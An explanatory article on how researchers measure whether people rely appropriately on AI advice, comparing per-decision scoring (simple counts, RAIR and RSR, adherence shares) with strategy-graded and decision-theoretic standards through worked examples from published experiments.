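# Judging reliance on AI advice case by case or by overall results

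## Following or overriding AI advice, and two ways to judge it

In an AI-advised decision, an AI recommends an answer and a person makes the final choice. For example, a radiologist may read a scan alongside a program's finding, a bank clerk may see a software forecast of whether a loan applicant will repay, or a buyer may ask a chatbot whether a used car is worth the asking price. The person can follow the advice or override it, but both the AI and the person make mistakes, so it isn't safe to always do one or the other. For more than twenty years, researchers in engineering psychology, human-computer interaction and philosophy have asked when a person relies on a machine's advice as they should. Much of their disagreement is about whether to judge each answer separately or the person's way of using the advice over many answers.

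### The steps of a decision

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, describe a process in which an AI makes a recommendation about one case, sometimes with an explanation, and a person then uses the details of the case and the AI's output to make the final decision. A fuller account would add that the person may already have an answer before the advice arrives, and that the correct answer may become known after the decision.

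Studies of AI advice often don't record the person's own first answer. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) showed 240 people used-car listings with photographs, technical details and an asking price, next to a verdict of "reasonable" or "overpriced" from the language model GPT-5.1. Participants then chose between the same two verdicts. When a participant agreed with the model that a car was overpriced, we can't tell from the data whether they relied on its verdict or reached the same conclusion from the listing.

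Most experimenters who study reliance therefore ask for an answer before they show the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) found this procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, assume in their theory that the person has made their own prediction, because without it nobody can work out how well the best combination of person and AI would have done. Someone at work who sees the advice at once may never form a view of their own, so these experiments probably measure more careful behavior than people's everyday behavior.

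The correct answer becomes known only after the decision, if at all. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that a person who had it when deciding would not need the AI. It takes months or years to learn whether police re-arrest a released defendant. A bank that turns down an applicant never learns whether that applicant would have repaid. In the used-car experiment, three automotive experts set the right verdict on each listing without seeing GPT-5.1's, so a verdict counts as right if it agrees with theirs.

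A person accepts AI advice by giving the AI's answer as their own final answer, and overrides it by giving a different one. On a yes/no question, the only different answer is the opposite one, so anyone who overrides wrong advice is right. With more options, a person can override wrong advice and still be wrong, as when a doctor rejects the AI's wrong diagnosis but settles on another wrong one. When the answer is a number, the person can also average their own estimate with the AI's, as Ferrario and colleagues note, and give a figure that matches neither.

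The reliance rate is the share of cases in which the person accepts the AI's answer. Guo and colleagues count only cases where the person's first answer differs from the advice, because when the two agree, one cannot tell whether the person followed the advice or kept their own answer.

### Accuracy, discrimination and complementary performance

Team accuracy is the share of final decisions, made by the person with AI advice, that are correct. On yes/no questions a correct final answer can come about in only two ways: the person accepts correct advice, or overrides wrong advice. That gives a simple sum:

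team accuracy = (share of advice that is correct × how often the person accepts correct advice) + (share of advice that is wrong × how often the person overrides wrong advice)

Mishra and colleagues picked car listings so that GPT-5.1's verdict was correct on 75% of them. Participants who saw only its overall verdict accepted 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice, so their team accuracy was 0.75 × 67.8 + 0.25 × 43.8, or 61.8%. Other participants also saw what the model concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone, with an explanation for each verdict, and their team accuracy was 66.9%. Both groups did worse than the 75% they would have averaged by accepting every verdict.

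Accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9% because participants agreed with the AI more often, and the AI was right three times out of four. They showed little change in discrimination, the ability to tell cases where the AI is right from cases where it is wrong. A person with this ability accepts correct advice much more often than wrong advice. With the bare verdict, participants accepted 67.8% of the correct advice and 56.2% of the wrong advice. With the fuller display, they accepted 77.4% and 64.6%, so the gap stayed at around twelve points. Mishra and colleagues studied lay people and excluded professional dealers and appraisers, who might have rejected more of the wrong verdicts.

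Researchers can infer little about the accuracy of people's decisions from the reliance rate alone. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an extreme example in which an AI is right in two thirds of cases and people follow it in two thirds of cases. If they override the AI exactly when it is wrong, they get every case right. If they override only correct advice, they get one third right.

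Complementary performance means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. On average, teams fall short of this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, on a scale whose unit is roughly the standard deviation of the scores. In the 171 comparisons where the experimenters had also tested the AI by itself, the combination did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35. The pool includes creative work as well as decisions, and AI agents did the searching and extracted the figures, with only small checks by the researchers. Still, the same three researchers found the same pattern in 2024, in an almost entirely different set of studies that mostly involved older kinds of AI.

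Human-AI teams sometimes achieve complementary performance, meaning they do better than either the person or the AI alone. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), a set of experiments with more than 1,500 participants, the AI systems were about as accurate as the people, and every kind of team did better than either alone. Explanations from the AI added almost nothing beyond a display of its confidence, because they raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Ferrario and colleagues caution that complementary performance is a relative measure, so two poor judges can achieve it and still perform poorly.

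### The two standards

The call for "appropriate reliance" comes from research on automation. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed cases where people relied on automation too much or too little. The pilots of an Airbus A320 left the autopilot in control even as it crashed the plane, while paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Researchers have since used "appropriate reliance" in two senses.

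Under the per-decision standard, reliance is appropriate only if the person accepts correct advice and overrides incorrect advice. Under the policy standard, reliance is appropriate if the person's rule for accepting and overriding advice produces the best expected result given the available information.

Mishra and colleagues use the per-decision standard, which Guo and colleagues describe as the typical definition in the field. Scores such as RAIR and RSR build on it by tracking how often people give up a wrong first answer for right advice and keep a right one against wrong advice. The policy standard depends on a rule, which can be as simple as "always accept" or as specific as "accept unless the photographs show damage that the description leaves out". Its best-known version is strategy-graded reliance, from Fok and Weld, who prefer it to the per-decision standard, which they call outcome-graded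 reliance. A researcher needs the truth about every case to apply the per-decision standard, while the policy standard requires knowing how often the person and the AI are right and what the person could have known when deciding.

Over-reliance means accepting too much advice and under-reliance means overriding too much, but the two standards can disagree about how much is too much. Guo and colleagues point to published experiments in which people working with an AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. The overall results suggest that people should have accepted more of the advice, which is under-reliance. But when the experimenters examined the decisions one by one, they traced most of the loss to people accepting wrong advice, and so reported over-reliance. These conflicting diagnoses leave it unclear whether to encourage people to accept more advice or warn them to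 accept less.

### A thousand cases

Suppose a person decides 1,000 yes/no cases with the help of an AI. The AI is right in 900 of them, and the person alone would be right in 700. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the person alone has a 70% chance of being right whether the AI is right or wrong. The cases then fall into four groups.

| | Cases | Where the number comes from | Person's first answer and AI advice |
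|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 630 | 70% of the 900 the AI gets right | agree |
| Only the AI right | 270 | 30% of the 900 the AI gets right | disagree |
| Only the person right | 70 | 70% of the 100 the AI gets wrong | disagree |
| Neither right | 30 | 30% of the 100 the AI gets wrong | agree |

The person and the AI disagree in 270 + 70 = 340 cases. In the 30 cases that both get wrong, they give the same answer, because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so no disagreement prompts the person to look again. A person who always picked the right side in a disagreement would get 970 cases right. Complementary performance here means getting more than 900 right.

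The calculation assumes that the person's and the AI's mistakes are independent, and the result depends heavily on this. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) measures the overlap of mistakes with the error correlation, which is high when the person and the AI go wrong on the same items. Suppose the AI is still right in 900 of 1,000 cases and the person in 700, but the person fails on every case that the AI fails on. Both are then right in 700 cases, only the AI in 200, and neither in 100. The AI is right in all 200 disagreements, so no method of choosing between the two answers can get more than 900 right. If the person is instead right on all 100 of the AI's errors, both are right in 600 cases, only the AI in 300 and only the person in 100, so perfect choices would get all 1,000 right.

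Real pairs of people and AI systems may be nearer the unhelpful end. In the experiment behind *Who Should I Trust* (2023), there were only a few cases that only the person or only the AI could get right, and the teams beat both the people and the AI by only about 3 to 4%. The figure of 70 cases in which only the person is right could well be too high.

A person who always accepts the AI's answer gets 900 cases right, 200 more than they would have alone, and repeats all 100 of the AI's errors. They gave up their own answer in 340 cases, 270 times for a better one and 70 times for a worse one. On the other 30 errors, their own answer would also have been wrong. Their reliance rate is 100%, their discrimination is zero, and their team accuracy equals the AI's.

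The same habit produces both the 200 extra right answers and the 70 discarded ones, and published researchers would disagree about whether a person with that habit relies on the AI appropriately. Raees and Papangelis write that people who go along with everything an accurate system suggests may well perform better, but they do not call that appropriate, because such people are merely complying. Lee and See, discussing operators who monitor machinery alongside other tasks, allow that relying on imperfect automation may be appropriate even though some outcomes will be wrong.

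## How each decision is scored against the truth

To apply the per-decision standard, a researcher needs the AI's advice, the person's final answer and the correct answer for each case. The researcher marks each decision as appropriate or inappropriate and calculates rates from these marks. There are several ways to do this, and they can give the same person very different scores.

### The simple count

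In the simplest method, accepting wrong advice counts as over-reliance and overriding correct advice counts as under-reliance:

over-reliance rate = wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice

under-reliance rate = correct advice overridden ÷ all correct advice

In the 1,000 cases described above, someone who always accepts the advice accepts all 100 wrong answers and overrides none of the 900 right ones. Their over-reliance rate is 100% and their under-reliance rate is 0%.

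The method misleads when the person and the AI happen to give the same answer. Suppose someone never looks at the advice. They make the same mistake as the AI on 30 of its 100 errors, and they answer wrongly on 270 of the 900 cases that the AI gets right. Their over-reliance and under-reliance rates are both 30%. The under-reliance figure is fair, since they would have done better to follow the advice, but the over-reliance figure is wrong because they never read it.

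### RAIR and RSR

To get around this problem, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked people to answer each question before seeing any advice and again afterwards. They also give an ethical reason for recording the first answer. If a physician misses a cancer, it matters whether the AI's advice led them to abandon a correct diagnosis or they would have missed it anyway.

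Schemmer and colleagues then set aside every case in which the first answer and the advice agree. They do this even if the person goes on to abandon the shared answer, since that person has relied on neither themselves nor the AI. That leaves the disagreements, and on a yes/no question exactly one side of each disagreement is right. The two scores divide them up:

RAIR = (first answer wrong, advice right, final answer right) ÷ (first answer wrong, advice right)

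RSR = (first answer right, advice wrong, final answer right) ÷ (first answer right, advice wrong)

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of a person's own mistakes that they let the AI correct. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of their own right answers that they keep when the AI is wrong. Both run from 0 to 1.

In the 1,000 cases, someone who always accepts lets the AI correct them in all 270 disagreements where it is right, and gives up their own right answer in all 70 where it is wrong, so their RAIR is 1 and their RSR is 0. Someone who never looks at the advice has a RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1, with no spurious over-reliance. If people stick to their answer whenever the AI agrees with it, the scores also give the number of right final answers:

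right answers = 630 + 270 × RAIR + 70 × RSR

A score of 1 on both measures would mean the maximum of 970 right answers. Schemmer and colleagues call this a theoretical goal and do not expect anyone to reach it, partly because some AI errors follow no pattern a person could learn to recognize.

They therefore set a lower bar for appropriate reliance, complementary performance. When the AI is more accurate than the person, the person must keep a right answer against wrong advice more often than they keep a wrong answer against right advice. In the running example, someone who keeps 35 of their 70 right answers can refuse correct advice in at most 34 of the 270 cases where they need it, which requires a RAIR of about 0.87. Someone who always accepts the AI's advice only matches its accuracy, so they fail this test as well. The test is odd because its scores grade single decisions while its pass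 mark depends on the overall result.

### The hotel review experiment

Schemmer and colleagues used the two scores to find out whether explanations help people rely on an AI. They recruited 200 people online, excluded one, and asked each of the rest to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The correct answers were known for certain because crowd workers had written the fake reviews for an earlier research project. Participants earned 12 cents for each correct decision on top of a fixed payment. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw which words in the review had pushed the AI towards "fake" or "genuine".

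The AI was right on 86% of reviews overall, but the researchers picked the 16 reviews so that it was right on eight and wrong on eight. They told participants nothing about its accuracy.

Without explanations, average RAIR was 29.6% and average RSR was 71.9%. With explanations, RAIR rose to 38.9%, a barely significant increase (p = 0.05), while RSR fell slightly to 69.5%, which could easily be chance. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that explanations reduced under-reliance. They argue that participants did not simply accept more advice regardless of whether it was correct, because then RSR would have dropped as well.

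They also read the RSR of 71.9% as a sign that participants without explanations could recognize wrong advice quite well, but these participants were probably just reluctant to change their minds. An RSR of 71.9% means that they switched to the AI's answer in 28.1% of the disagreements where it was wrong, and they switched about as often, in 29.6%, where it was right. With explanations, participants switched in 38.9% of the disagreements where the AI was right and 30.5% of those where it was wrong. That gap of about eight points is the best evidence in the experiment that explanations improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad.

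The evidence is thin, though. Each participant saw only eight pieces of wrong advice, so anyone whose first answer was right on half of them had four cases from which to calculate an RSR. People also find it hard to spot fake reviews, and participants' first answers were right only about 55% of the time. Neither group reached complementary performance, so by the researchers' own definition neither showed appropriate reliance. Accuracy fell from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9% after it in the group without explanations, and rose from 53.9% to 56.3% in the group with them.

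Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that asking people to commit to a first answer may have made them cling to it, which could explain why RAIR was so low. They suggest that researchers could instead predict the first answer with a model trained on answers people gave without an AI.

### Scoring without a first answer

In many workplaces the case and the AI's recommendation reach the person together. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, developed a way to score yes/no decisions of this type. They sort each decision into one of four outcomes:

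- correct adherence, when the person accepts correct advice
- wrong adherence, when the person accepts wrong advice
- correct overriding, when the person overrides wrong advice
- wrong overriding, when the person overrides correct advice

The four shares add up to 100%. Correct adherence and correct overriding together make up the team's accuracy, correct adherence and wrong adherence make up the share of advice that the person accepts, and correct adherence and wrong overriding make up the AI's accuracy. A researcher who knows those three totals can therefore work out all four shares, starting with this one:

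correct adherence = (AI accuracy + share of advice accepted + team accuracy − 100%) ÷ 2

Schoeffer and colleagues imagine an experiment in which an AI is right 70% of the time. People who cannot tell its good advice from its bad accept half of its advice and get 50% of the cases right. One type of explanation leads them to accept 30% of the advice, and another leads them to accept 90%. Accuracy rises to 60% with both types, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would report that the explanations work equally well.

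Per 100 cases, the people who accept 30% of the AI's advice accept 30 correct answers and no wrong ones. They catch all 30 of the AI's errors but also override 40 correct answers, so they need to learn when to trust the AI more. The people who accept 90% accept 60 correct answers and all 30 wrong ones, and the 10 answers they override are all correct.

To measure this difference, Schoeffer and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest accuracy possible for someone who accepts a given share of the advice, then score how far up that range the person falls. When the AI is 70% accurate, people who accept 30% of its advice can be right 0% to 60% of the time. The group that accepts 30% is right 60% of the time, the top of its range, so it gets a quality score of 1. People who accept 90% can be right 60% to 80% of the time. The other group is also right 60% of the time, but that is the bottom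 of its range, so it gets a 0.

In the running example, the person who always accepts has 90% correct adherence, 10% wrong adherence and no overrides. Their quality score is undefined, because anyone who accepts everything gets exactly the AI's accuracy, so the range has zero width and the formula divides by zero. That seems right, since a person who never overrides gives no evidence of whether they could override well.

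### Different labels for the same behavior

Researchers have not settled on one of these methods. Raees and Papangelis narrowed 729 search results to 22 peer-reviewed experiments that measured appropriate reliance from people's behavior. Ten used the simple count, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, and ten used RAIR and RSR. The other two used a "dominance" view, which Federico Cabitza and colleagues proposed in 2023 to measure whether the AI's influence made the person's decision better or worse.

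The table below follows Raees and Papangelis's table comparing the labels. The last column adds how often each row occurs when someone accepts the advice in all 1,000 cases.

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Simple count | RAIR and RSR | Dominance view | Always accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | not counted | detrimental reliance | 30 |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate | not counted | beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
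| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance | 0 |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance | 270 |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance | 70 |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance | 0 |
| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | not counted | detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
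| right | right | right | appropriate | not counted | beneficial reliance | 630 |

The 270 cases in which the AI corrects the person's mistake get the oddest label. They are appropriate reliance under the simple count but beneficial over-reliance under the dominance view. The 30 cases in which the person and the AI make the same mistake are over-reliance under the simple count, while RAIR and RSR exclude them.

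Over-reliance percentages are also hard to compare without checking how each paper defines the term. The person who always accepts has an over-reliance rate of 100% if the researcher divides accepted wrong advice by all wrong advice. In an appendix, Raees and Papangelis instead divide the number of right first answers that the person gave up for wrong advice by the number of disagreements, which gives 70 out of 340, or 21%. Schoeffer and colleagues look at a person's overall acceptance rate, and say that someone over-relies if that rate is higher than the share of advice that is correct.

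Thirteen of the 22 experiments reported a separate over-reliance score, and eight reported an under-reliance score. Raees and Papangelis think researchers somewhat neglect people who turn down good advice.

Raees and Papangelis object that people who accept everything from a highly accurate system are "merely complying with the system". Their objection is about how people reach their decisions, which none of the scores measures. Someone who clicks "accept" without reading gets a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and so does someone who follows the AI every time because they have checked its record and found that they can't improve on it.

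### The case for scoring each decision

The best argument for the per-decision standard is that it shows why a team did well, which team accuracy cannot. A person who always accepts the AI's advice gets 900 cases right, and so does a person who uses the advice to correct 220 of their 270 mistakes and keeps 50 of their 70 right answers when the advice is wrong.

| | Always accepts | Chooses case by case |
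|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 900 | 850 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 100 | 50 |
| Wrong advice overridden | 0 | 50 |
| Correct advice overridden | 0 | 50 |
| RAIR | 1 | 0.81 |
| RSR | 0 | 0.71 |
| Right answers | 900 | 900 |

An employer who looks only at accuracy would see no reason to prefer either person. Suppose the AI then gets worse, perhaps because a new version has a fault or the cases have changed, and is right on only 600 of the next 1,000. The person who always accepts its advice also gets 600 right. If the other person's RAIR and RSR stay the same and their own answers are still right 70% of the time, they get about 767 right. People's habits may shift when an AI starts to fail, so the exact figure means little, but this person can catch errors, which the one who always accepts has never tried to do.

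Accuracy can rise simply because people accept more advice from an AI that is usually right, as happened in the used-car experiment. Designers and testers who want people to catch the AI's errors therefore can't tell from higher accuracy alone whether people are catching more of them. A higher RSR would be a good sign, provided RAIR had not fallen.

The standard also treats reliance as a skill that people have to different degrees and can improve. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *AI, Take the Wheel*. They ran two trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players in nine teams. Each team worked with two AI systems at a time, chosen from a pool of 16 that varied widely in accuracy. On the questions relevant here, the team first agreed on its own answer, then saw the two AI answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. The researchers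 recorded 1,440 of these decisions.

Teams that were good at trivia were not always good at using the AI. Some strong teams kept their own answers too often, some weak teams gave up right answers too easily, and teams in the middle struck the best balance. When the two AI systems disagreed, the rate at which teams picked the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament. With only nine teams and a different theme for each round, we can't be sure how much of the increase was due to learning, but it fits the idea that people can learn to judge advice separately from learning the subject.

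### The demand for zero errors

On yes/no questions, a decision is appropriate under the simple count exactly when the final answer is right, so the share of appropriate decisions equals team accuracy. The person who always accepts the AI's advice and the person who chooses case by case both make 900 appropriate decisions out of 1,000.

The two standards differ on the remaining 100 decisions. Under the per-decision standard, each one counts as inappropriate reliance, and reliance as a whole is appropriate only when both error rates are zero. A supporter of the policy standard would object that this judges people by answers they could not have known when they decided.

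Following Schemmer and colleagues, Gor and colleagues measured over-reliance as how often a team gave up a right answer for a wrong one from the AI, and under-reliance as how often a team whose own answer was wrong failed to take a right one that an AI had offered. They write that "both optimal rates are 0%", but concede in a footnote that nobody will reach 0% because some questions are badly written and some information is out of date.

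The teams did very well by most measures. Their own first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Someone who always knew which of the two AI systems to pick would have been right 77.6% of the time. The teams over-relied in 1.7% of the cases where their first answer was right, and missed 3.9% of their chances to take a correct answer from the AI. They adopted correct AI answers far more readily than the people judging hotel reviews did, perhaps because trivia players usually know when they don't know something. In about half of the cases, the team had no answer of its own or wasn't confident in it, and it then nearly always took an AI answer.

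Gor and colleagues nevertheless describe the teams as falling short of the best use of AI. They have good reason to examine the remaining errors, because the errors cluster. When one AI system backed a team's wrong answer and the other offered the right one, teams stayed with the wrong answer 64.5% of the time, though there were few such cases. When both AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up a right one more than 10% of the time. Confidence scores were little help, and teams that chose between answers by comparing the scores were right only 52.3% of the time. Designers can use these patterns, which can't be found from the 81.7% figure, to decide what to fix.

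A target of zero errors is useful because it leads researchers to examine each one. It is much less useful for testing whether a particular team relied on the AI appropriately, because every team fails it, including teams that made the best use of what they could know.

In another part of the same tournaments, teams could let an AI teammate answer questions by itself or mute it for the rest of the game. Gor and colleagues instead graded these choices by the points a team gained over the whole game. Eight of the nine teams gained from muting, and those eight got 79% of the points that a team with perfect knowledge of the questions and the AI's answers could have gained. A team that came out ahead was not marked down for one or two wrong answers from an AI it had left on.

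## How a way of relying is judged by its expected result

A trivia team that leaves an AI switched on makes that choice before it knows how the AI will answer the remaining questions. Fok and Weld would judge this choice, and all reliance on AI advice, by what a person could expect when deciding. They suggest that researchers either adopt this standard or drop the term "appropriate reliance".

### Two objections to judging by outcomes

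Fok and Weld object that nobody can apply the per-decision standard until they know the right answer. The standard therefore can't help someone who is still deciding. Fok and Weld ask whether it was inappropriate for a patient to see the best doctor in the world if the patient then had an unlucky result. Most people would say no if asked in the abstract, though experiments on blame suggest that a bad result often affects how people judge a decision.

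This is less of a problem when the standard is used for research, because experimenters usually know the right answers when they score people's decisions. Fok and Weld also admit that researchers can measure complementary performance only afterwards, but still call it "the holy grail".

Their other objection concerns two loan applications with identical details. The AI forecasts that both applicants are unlikely to default. One then repays and the other defaults. Under the per-decision standard, a clerk who accepts both forecasts over-relies once, and a clerk who overrides both under-relies once. To rely appropriately both times, a clerk would have to treat identical applications differently and guess correctly which borrower will repay.

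The problem arises whenever the result depends on things nobody can foresee. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), which deals with forecasts in courts, schools and other public services, similarly criticizes researchers who count "incorrect switches". A person may keep their own answer because it is more likely to be right, and the researcher will still mark them down if the unlikely thing happens. The objection is weaker for questions with a fixed answer. Two identical law exam questions have the same correct answer, so a person doesn't need luck to get both right, although they may need knowledge they don't have.

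### Judging by what was likely

Under Fok and Weld's alternative, strategy-graded reliance, a person relies on an AI appropriately if they accept its recommendation when it is more likely to be right than they are, and reject it otherwise. Fok and Weld imagine a person who has been right 60% of the time and an AI that has been right 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure about a case and accepts the AI's answer, which turns out to be wrong. This is over-reliance under the per-decision standard but appropriate under the strategy-graded one.

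Accepting the AI's advice was sensible because the AI was far more likely to be right. Over 100,000 yes/no cases, the AI makes about one mistake and the person makes about 40,000. If their mistakes are independent, the odds are about 67,000 to 1 that the AI is right when the two disagree.

The AI in this example is so much more accurate than the person that hardly anyone would defend overriding it. The same reasoning is harder to accept when the two are closely matched. If the AI is right 75% of the time and the person 70%, again with independent mistakes, the AI is right in about 56% of their disagreements. A person who knows nothing else about the cases does best by always accepting the AI's answer. Under the strategy-graded standard, all of that reliance is appropriate, including the 44% of disagreements in which the person gives up a right answer for a wrong one.

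### Avery and Blake

Fok and Weld use another example to separate good reliance from good performance. Two people, Avery and Blake, sort images into 1,000 possible classes. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. The AI is right only 10% of the time, but it gives explanations that allow both of them to tell whether its answer is correct. Each accepts the AI's answer when it is correct and otherwise works out their own. Their expected accuracy is:

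Avery: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%

Blake: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%

Both have almost perfect reliance under the per-decision standard, yet their results are 27 points apart. In 45% of all cases, Blake rejects a wrong answer from the AI and then gives a different wrong answer. These cases still count as appropriate reliance, because Blake was right to reject the advice.

Fok and Weld count this against the per-decision standard, but it counts equally against their own. Avery and Blake both follow the AI exactly when it is more likely to be right than they are, so both have perfect strategy-graded reliance too. Both also achieve complementary performance, and Blake gains five points from the AI while Avery gains two. The example is a reason not to use any measure of reliance as a substitute for accuracy. Fok and Weld accept this when they recommend overall performance as the better goal for a human-AI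 team.

### Scores as measures of skill

Researchers who score decisions against the truth can reply that they seldom judge a single choice. They measure a skill by counting choices over many cases, where good and bad luck roughly cancel out. Raees and Papangelis quote Schemmer and colleagues, who define appropriate reliance as a skill of this kind, people's ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on lawyers' use of AI, defines appropriate reliance "output by output" but measures it with two rates, how often a lawyer accepts correct output and how often they catch incorrect output.

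The reply works for the unlucky patient, since one bad result hardly changes a rate over hundreds of cases. It works less well for the loans. Suppose 100 applicants have identical details, the AI forecasts that all of them will repay, and 90 do. A clerk who accepts every forecast accepts all 90 correct ones and all 10 wrong ones. The rates correctly show that the clerk did not tell good forecasts from bad.

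A second clerk might get the same rates on 100 very different applications by accepting every forecast without opening the files, even though a careful reader would have spotted eight of the ten defaults. Unlike the first clerk, this one had a chance to show skill and didn't use it. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs to know how well anyone could have done with the same information.

The scores also depend on how readily people accept advice. In Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment, the fuller displays raised accuracy because participants accepted more of the advice.

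One can allow for this by comparing the two acceptance rates. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a study of advice from language models, does so with a ratio based on the cases in which the person's first answer and the advice conflict:

appropriate reliance ratio = share of correct advice accepted ÷ share of wrong advice accepted

Someone who accepts advice at random accepts correct and wrong advice at about the same rate, so their ratio is about 1 however much they accept. In the 1,000 cases, the person who chooses case by case accepts 220 of 270 pieces of correct advice and 20 of 70 pieces of wrong advice, for a ratio of 2.9. An extremely cautious person who accepts only 27 of the 270 and one of the 70 has a ratio of 7. This person is good at telling which advice to trust, but they reject so much correct advice that they get only 726 cases right, 174 fewer than someone who accepts everything.

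### What the person could have known

Whether the AI is "more likely to be right" depends on what one knows about the case. Fok and Weld give four options for which information should count.

The simplest basis for relying on AI is past performance. A person who knows only that the AI has been right more often than they have should always accept its answer. Fok and Weld point out that this policy can't achieve complementary performance.

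A person can also consider the details of the case. Fok and Weld compare this to a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works well but can fail in unusual scenes such as snowy landscapes. Experienced photographers recognize these scenes and can set the exposure themselves without knowing which setting the camera would choose. This resembles delegation, where the AI handles some kinds of case and a person handles the rest.

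Some AI systems are rarely wrong when they recommend yes and often wrong when they recommend no, so a person can accept every yes and look closely at every no. Suppose the AI recommends yes in 400 of the 1,000 cases, with 10 mistakes, and no in the other 600, with 90 mistakes. Someone who looks closely only at the 600 could catch up to 90% of the AI's errors.

The last source is the AI's explanation, which Fok and Weld think rarely adds anything unless the person can use it to check the answer. If an AI claims that there is a way through a maze and draws the path, anyone can check whether the path works. A path that crosses a wall, though, does not prove that the maze has no other way through. When an AI instead highlights the words that led it to call a film review positive, the reader still has to judge the review.

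The same decision can be appropriate on one of these bases and inappropriate on another. A photographer who leaves the camera on automatic in the snow relies on the automatic setting appropriately if only its past performance counts, but over-relies on it if the scene counts too. Fok and Weld do not settle how to judge someone who could have noticed the snow but paid no attention. If all information counted, including how the case turned out, the strategy-graded standard would become the per-decision standard, so its supporters have to limit which information counts. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* limits it to the information the person had when they decided. That limit is clear enough in an experiment where everyone sees the same screen, but less clear for a bank clerk who could have telephoned the applicant's employer.

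Fok and Weld also don't make clear whose estimate of the odds matters. They warn that strategy-graded reliance may not lead to complementary performance, because a person who misjudges their own accuracy relative to the AI's may do worse with it. This could mean that an overconfident doctor who rejects good advice is relying on it appropriately, if the doctor sincerely expects to do better without it. It seems more natural to say that the doctor is relying badly because of a mistaken belief, in which case the verdict has to depend on the real odds.

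### Measuring the distance from the best possible result

Guo and colleagues aim to define exactly what it means to judge reliance by its strategy, using the real odds of being right. They treat the person's own answer and the AI's answer as two recommendations that someone, usually the same person, then chooses between. They compare whoever chooses with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the case and both recommendations, and who knows how often each is right in cases of that kind but not which one is right this time.

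The person and the AI disagree in 340 of the 1,000 cases, and the AI is right in 270 of those. Suppose that in 100 of the disagreements the file contains a handwritten letter that the AI cannot read. The person is right in 60 of these and the AI in 40. In the other 240, the person is right in 10 and the AI in 230. Each right answer is worth one point.

The *reliance rate* covers only the disagreements, as before:

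reliance rate = disagreements where the person accepts the AI's answer ÷ all disagreements

The *rational baseline* is the best result available to someone who must always follow the AI or always follow their own judgment:

rational baseline = the higher of the AI's score and the person's score = 900

The *rational benchmark* is the score of the rational decision-maker, who chooses the answer with the better odds in each kind of case. They keep their own answer when there is a letter and accept the AI's when there isn't:

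rational benchmark = 630 + 60 + 230 = 920

The best combination of person and AI gets 20 more answers right than the better of the two alone. Guo and colleagues call this difference the value of rational complementation. The rational decision-maker accepts the AI's answer in 240 of the 340 disagreements, so the appropriate reliance rate is 71%. A person with a higher rate over-relies on the AI, and one with a lower rate under-relies.

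The *mis-reliant benchmark* is the best score that anyone could get at a given reliance rate. Suppose someone accepts the AI's answer in 290 of the 340 disagreements, a rate of 85%. The best way to do this is to accept it in all 240 cases without a letter and in 50 of those with one. On average they get 230 of the 240 right, 20 of the 50 they accept and 30 of the 50 they don't:

mis-reliant benchmark at 85% = 630 + 230 + 20 + 30 = 910

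Guo and colleagues then divide a person's shortfall from the rational benchmark into two parts. *Reliance loss* comes from accepting the AI's answer too often or too rarely. *Discrimination loss* comes from accepting it in the wrong cases:

reliance loss = (rational benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark) ÷ (rational benchmark − rational baseline)

discrimination loss = (mis-reliant benchmark − person's score) ÷ (rational benchmark − rational baseline)

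Suppose the person who accepts 290 answers accepts 247 correct ones and 43 wrong ones, and so gets 904 cases right. Their reliance loss is (920 − 910) ÷ 20, or 50%, and their discrimination loss is (910 − 904) ÷ 20, or 30%. The table compares them with the two people from the earlier example who each get 900 right.

| | Always accepts | Chooses case by case | Accepts 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements where the person accepts | 340 | 240 | 290 |
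| Reliance rate | 100% | 71% | 85% |
| Mis-reliant benchmark | 900 | 920 | 910 |
| Right answers | 900 | 900 | 904 |
| Reliance loss | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Discrimination loss | 0% | 100% | 30% |

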